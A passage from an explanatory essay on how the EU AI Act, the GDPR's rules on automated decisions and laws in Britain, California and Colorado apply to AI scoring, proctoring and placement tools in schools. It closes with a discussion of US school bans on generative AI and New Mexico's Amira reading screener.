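The education chapter of the draft doesn't mention dropout scores, but it says that learning analytics platforms, which track students' engagement and progress and give teachers "insights", are not high-risk. Joel's risk score looks much like the output of such a platform if the counsellor uses it only to decide whom to talk to. If the supplier intends the score to be used to assign students to the compulsory catch-up class, the system is probably high-risk, because it assigns them to a course. No exemption could then apply, because predicting that Joel will drop out is profiling. This distinction between uses roughly matches the ladder of responses to an alert.

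A school can also change a system's risk category by changing how it uses the system. Under the Act, an organisation that uses a lower-risk system for a high-risk purpose can take on the supplier's duties. A school could take on those duties if it bought a dashboard for starting conversations and then used it to decide which students to place in remedial classes.

#### Where the categories miss the stakes

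The legal risk categories match the potential harm less well for cheating. Software that watches students during an exam is high-risk, but the Commission excludes software that checks homework and essays for plagiarism because it doesn't monitor anyone during a test. The same reasoning would seem to exclude most uses of AI-text detectors, even though an accusation based on a detector can lead to the same disciplinary hearing as one based on exam monitoring.

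One of the draft's examples is hard to defend. An online exam supervisor suspects a student of cheating and asks an AI system to confirm or deny it. The system analyses the student's keystrokes and mouse movements and reports that they are consistent with cheating. The Commission would exempt this as improving a finished human activity. But the supervisor hasn't yet decided whether the student cheated, and judging a student's honesty from her behaviour looks a lot like profiling. The experiments with teachers also give little reason to think that a supervisor who already suspects the student would reject a wrong report.

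The Act does not cover every algorithmic decision, because its definition of AI excludes rules that people wrote for a computer to carry out, such as "Flag everyone who misses 10% of school days". This gives schools another reason to prefer simple rules. But a simple rule attached to a harsh response can do just as much harm, and only other laws then protect the student.

### What suppliers and schools have to do

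The supplier of a high-risk system must manage its risks, check the quality of its data, test its accuracy, document how it works and design it so that people can oversee it. Limante lists training staff, keeping logs and assigning human oversight among the duties of schools and other users. Public bodies must also register their use of the system and assess its effect on fundamental rights. The school must make this assessment, the closest the Act comes to a full proportionality test, before it starts using the system.

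The Act's article on oversight explicitly mentions automation bias, which is unusual for a law. The supplier must design and deliver the system so that the people overseeing it can understand its limits, stay aware of that bias, and disregard or reverse its output. The school must choose overseers with the necessary competence, training, authority and support. Oversight must also be proportionate to the system's risks and autonomy.

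These conditions are sensible, but a school could satisfy much of the wording with a training session and an override button. Warnings alone do little to reduce automation bias, and the Act sets no minimum share of errors that reviewers must catch. Planting a few false recommendations would show whether the oversight worked, but the Act does not specifically require this.

A school must tell students when it uses a high-risk system to make or assist decisions about them. Eduverse's *Artificial Intelligence Act (Regulation (EU) 2024/1689)* also lists their rights to complain to the national authority and to receive an explanation of individual decisions based on Annex III systems. Companies can face fines of up to €15 million or 3% of worldwide turnover for breaking most of the duties, and up to €35 million or 7% for using a banned system. Each country decides to what extent it fines public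 bodies, including state schools.

### When the duties start

The high-risk duties were due to apply from 2 August 2026. The European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), known as the Digital Omnibus on AI, postponed them to 2 December 2027 for the uses listed in Annex III, including all four uses in education. The regulation took effect on 27 July 2026, six days before the original deadline.

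The official reason was that the national authorities and the technical standards, which tell suppliers how to comply, were late. The standards bodies had missed deadlines in April and August 2025. European Parliament Research's *AI Act* (2025), updated in October 2026, reports that only one standard for high-risk systems, on quality management, had come out by then.

Many students will wait longer, because a system already on the market on 2 December 2027 doesn't have to comply unless its design changes significantly after that date. The exception also covers copies sold later, so a supplier that sells its placement tool to one college in November 2027 can go on selling the same tool to others for years. Suppliers and users of systems intended for public authorities have until 2 August 2030 to comply, but a private university could keep using an unchanged system indefinitely. It is unclear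 whether retraining a model every year, as Wisconsin did, would count as a significant change.

Several duties apply in the meantime:

- The ban on emotion recognition has been in force since February 2025.
- Schools and suppliers must take measures to support their staff's AI literacy, although the Omnibus says they need not guarantee any particular level.
- Since August 2026, suppliers of chatbots have had to make sure that people know they are talking to an AI, unless it is obvious.
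- The GDPR applies in full, as do the laws against discrimination.

The Omnibus did not postpone the right to an explanation, but that right covers only high-risk systems, and the article that defines them doesn't apply until December 2027. A student who demands an explanation before then has a stronger case under the GDPR.

### When a score counts as the decision

Article 22 of the GDPR gives people the right not to be subject to a decision based *solely* on automated processing if it has legal or similarly significant effects on them. This right does not apply if the decision is necessary for a contract with the person, is authorised by a law that provides safeguards, or is based on the person's explicit consent. Under the contract and consent exceptions, the person can still demand human intervention, give their own view and contest the decision. The preamble adds that such decisions should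 not concern children.

In December 2023 the Court of Justice made it harder for schools to avoid the rule on "solely" automated decisions by having somebody click "approve". The case concerned SCHUFA, Germany's largest credit agency. A bank had refused a woman a loan after SCHUFA gave it a poor score for her. When she asked SCHUFA how it had calculated the score, it gave her only general information, citing trade secrecy. SCHUFA argued that it had only produced the score and that the bank had made the decision.

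The court disagreed. It held that calculating the score was itself an automated decision if the bank "draws strongly" on it. According to the German court that referred the case, a poor score led the bank to refuse a loan almost every time. The Court of Justice was also concerned that if only the bank's refusal counted as a decision, the woman could not get an explanation from SCHUFA, and the bank could not give her one because it didn't know how the score worked.

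The case was about credit, so applying it to schools is an inference. Suppose Joel's school has 1,000 students and its software flags 230 of them. Counsellors put 221 of the flagged students (96%) in the compulsory class, along with 8 of the 770 others (1%), so placements almost always match the flag. This agreement doesn't prove that counsellors draw strongly on the flag, because they might have studied every file and reached the same conclusion. But most flags of this kind are false alarms, and counsellors who judged each case for themselves would probably reject more than 9 of the 230. If they also spend only three minutes on each case, the school would struggle to show that a person made the decision.

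Article 22 would then depend on how much the decision affects Joel. A mentor he can turn down is unlikely to count as a significant effect. The compulsory class could be argued either way, and a year in a remedial course that delays a degree probably does count. Not being flagged can also have a significant effect. If a school offers scarce tutoring only to flagged students, a struggling student with a low risk score is refused help because of that score, much as the woman was refused a loan.

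A state school usually has no contract with the student, and the facial recognition rulings show that consent carries little legal weight in schools. The school can therefore usually justify a decision that falls under Article 22 only if a national law authorises the decision and sets safeguards. Without such a law, the school has to make the class voluntary or give its counsellors the time, information and authority to decide for themselves.

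Responsibility may also differ from the SCHUFA case, because SCHUFA calculated scores for its own business, while a supplier of school software often processes data on the school's instructions. The school would then have to answer the student. In a later case, in February 2025, the court held that people are entitled to a clear explanation of the procedure and principles actually used on their data, and that a complicated formula is not enough. A school that can't get such an explanation from its supplier should not rely on the score for a significant decision.

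Adding a human reviewer does not change whether a system is high-risk under the AI Act, but Article 22 of the GDPR may not apply to a decision if the reviewer really makes it.

### Britain, California and Colorado

Britain kept the GDPR when it left the EU, but its Data (Use and Access) Act 2025 replaced Article 22 with looser rules that took effect in February 2026. A school can now let software make significant decisions alone in most cases, provided that the school tells the student, lets her respond, and lets her contest the decision and have a person intervene. Stricter limits remain for sensitive data such as health or ethnicity. The rules apply if there was no "meaningful human involvement", so a school should not be able to avoid them by having someone approve a list without reading it.

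The California privacy agency's rules on automated decisions took effect in January 2026, but businesses have until January 2027 to comply with the main duties. In education, the rules cover admission to a programme, the award of credentials, and suspension or expulsion. They don't clearly cover placement in a remedial course. They define human involvement better than most laws do, because the person must know how to interpret the output, analyse it along with other relevant information, and have the authority to change the decision. But the rules apply only to for-profit businesses above a certain size, so they protect students at some private colleges but not at public schools.

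Suppose software places a student on a programme and no one really reviews the result:

| | Is this allowed? | What can the student demand? | Are state schools covered? |
|---|---|---|---|
| EU | Only if a law, a contract or explicit consent permits it | An explanation, human intervention and a chance to contest the result | Yes |
| Britain | Usually, with safeguards | Much the same | Yes |
| California, from 2027 | Yes, after notice | An explanation, and usually an opt-out or an appeal to a person | No |

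Colorado passed a broader law in 2024. It covered AI that was a substantial factor in decisions about educational enrolment or opportunity, and required impact assessments, reasonable care to prevent discrimination, and an appeal with human review where feasible. Legislators postponed its start from February to June 2026. In May 2026 they appear to have replaced it with a narrower law, due to start in January 2027, that focuses on notice, explanations and human review. Because the rules have changed repeatedly, schools and suppliers there should check the current text rather than rely on this or any other summary.

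The Council of Europe, a human-rights organisation separate from the EU, opened a treaty on AI for signature in September 2024. Under it, governments should scale their measures to the severity and likelihood of harm, which is close to proportionality. But the treaty binds only states that ratify it and gives a student no direct claim against a school. The Council has also been working on a legal instrument for AI in education. The Council's existing guidance on profiling children is stricter than the Commission's draft, which may leave dropout scores outside the high-risk category.

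### Should schools ban AI instead?

In 2026 the American debate moved from safeguards to bans. *Will Kids Pay the Price for AI Panic?*, an opinion piece by Casap, a former Google executive who opposes blanket bans, describes the main disputes. In September New York City announced a one-year moratorium on student-facing generative AI for about 600,000 children, up to eighth grade. Days later Los Angeles removed generative AI from every student's district device.

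#### New Mexico's reading screener

In 2025 New Mexico began using Amira, a program that listens to children read aloud and notes where they hesitate or misread a word. The state initially required districts to use it three times a year from kindergarten to second grade. Parents in Santa Fe and Albuquerque objected, and 35 state lawmakers asked what happens to the recordings of children's voices. Santa Fe and Los Alamos paused the program over concerns that the company was using the recordings to train commercial products. Districts can now opt out.

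The best argument for the screener is that the alternatives are worse. New Mexico's fourth-graders have the lowest reading scores in the country, and a child who falls behind in reading finds it harder to learn everything else. Listening to 25 children for ten minutes each, three times a year, would take a teacher 12.5 hours, and she might still miss errors that the software catches. The state's previous computer-based screener flagged 45% of first-graders as showing signs of dyslexia, while Amira flagged 16.7%, which Casap says is in line with national estimates. If a flag leads only to extra help with reading, a mistake does the child fairly little harm. On this view, the screener passes both the necessity and balance tests.

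The best argument against it is that schools need to screen children for reading problems, but not in this way. A company can tell a teacher that a six-year-old confuses "b" and "d" without training its products on the child's voice. The state could have required the company to delete each recording after scoring it and not use it for anything else. If that would work as well, the more intrusive version fails the necessity test however accurate the screener is. The balance test is also harder to meet when children are too young to understand what they are giving up and nobody can easily remove their voices from a model trained on them.

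The figures don't show whether Amira is accurate. In a group of 100 first-graders, it would flag about 28 fewer than the old test. Casap believes the old test wrongly labeled these children, often because English was not their first language, but some may be cases that Amira missed. A program that flagged 17 children in 100 at random would match the national estimate just as well. Casap acknowledges that speech recognition can also misjudge children with accents or speech differences. To check Amira's accuracy, the state could have specialists assess a random sample of flagged and unflagged children without seeing the software's results. Casap calls the science of teaching reading settled, but that science is evidence for phonics rather than for Amira.

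The objection to the recordings is therefore a better reason to strictly limit their use than to abandon the screener. Until those limits exist, letting families opt out is a reasonable compromise, provided that a teacher still tests the reading of any child who opts out.

#### Chatbots in New York and Los Angeles

The case for a pause is stronger for chatbots. Young children learned to read and do arithmetic before chatbots existed, so the school can teach these skills without a tool that collects data or does the child's work. In the Turkish trial, neither version of the chatbot improved students' exam results. The burden of proof is on the school, and a one-year pause is easy to reverse.

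Opponents can reply that a ban also burdens students, so it has to pass the same tests. If the aim is to stop children copying answers, a district could block open chatbots and allow tutors that give only hints. A ban on every student device also applies the same rule to seventeen-year-olds and seven-year-olds, and students with no other access to a tutor at home lose the most. These are good objections to Los Angeles's broad restriction, but they are weaker against New York's pause, which is temporary and applies only through eighth grade, though the city would need to use the year to test which tools help.

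As Casap describes them, both policies restrict generative AI that students use themselves. Neither is aimed at the software that makes the most consequential decisions about students, such as a model that assigns maths courses or one that produces a risk score for a counsellor's dashboard. Students may never see this software.
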